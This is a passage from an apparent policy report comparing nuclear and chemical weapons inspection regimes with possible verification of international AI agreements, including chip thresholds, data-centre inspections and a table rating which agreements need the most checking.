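Arms control offers two working inspection systems for comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out inspections under the 1993 treaty banning those weapons.

| | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | AI |
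|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Declared weapons, and listed chemicals above set amounts | Chips, and the operations they perform |
| How intrusive it is | Seals, cameras, samples and regular visits | Visits to military sites and ordinary chemical plants | Devices or people inside commercial data centres |
| How long it took | Agency founded in 1957, full safeguards from the early 1970s, stronger powers from 1997 | Negotiations from about 1980, inspections from 1997 | Research since about 2020, no working system |

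The most important difference, shown in the first row, is how quickly the thresholds change. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays much the same from year to year, whereas the equivalent number of chips may shrink sixfold. A chip limit that is safe today may therefore be dangerous by the time diplomats agree on it.

Chemical inspections are also the closer match for AI because the inspectors visit factories that make legitimate products and have trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access" let a factory cover sensitive equipment or switch off its computers during certain visits. In an AI data centre, inspectors would need to check the computers themselves, so the operator would have to protect its secrets without hiding the computers or switching them off.

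Hidden sites have also been a serious problem for nuclear inspectors. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked towards a nuclear weapon while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. The discovery of this work led to the stronger powers of 1997, which let inspectors look more widely for undeclared activity.

Even with good instruments, governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing the monitoring methods for a complete ban.

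AI governance cannot wait for a complete verification system, but it may be able to start without one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. It concludes that with such a system and better ways to check hardware, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those arms control has already managed. This conclusion applies to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so it will weaken if developers need fewer. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore how the two countries could develop checking methods that both trust, though they say some methods are more mature than others.

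### Which agreements need the most checking

An agreement needs more checking when a party could gain more by cheating in secret, or when the other could be hurt more badly before finding out. The table lists agreements from least to most demanding. The ratings for shared knowledge, joint projects, training rules and weapons follow Harack and colleagues, who deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres.

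| Agreement | Checking needed | Could governments check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify each other of incidents | Little | Well enough, because silence gains little |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Little | Yes, if the sender can accept some misuse |
| Pool resources in a joint project | Moderate | Yes, because partners see how the project uses them |
| Declare large training runs in advance | Strong | Only for the largest clusters |
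| Regulate how companies train and run models | Very strong | No, but probably after five years of serious work |
| Restrict how AI weapons behave | Very strong | Hardly, and only to a limited extent in five years |

The dialogues and expert exchanges that Camp and Bachman recommend also belong near the top. An agreement to report incidents needs little checking because a government that stays silent leaves its rival no worse off than it would be without an agreement. Serious incidents also often become public anyway, as the Hugging Face breach did. But a month without reports may mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it.

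Declaring large training runs is the most interesting option in between. Daley uses it as his test case because both governments could continue developing AI without accepting a cap. Each would get some warning of what the other was about to build. But a government that expected to win a decisive lead would have little reason to join. The warning would also have to come before the developer had trained the model and copied it. Inspectors who discovered an undeclared run after that could prove a violation but no longer prevent it.
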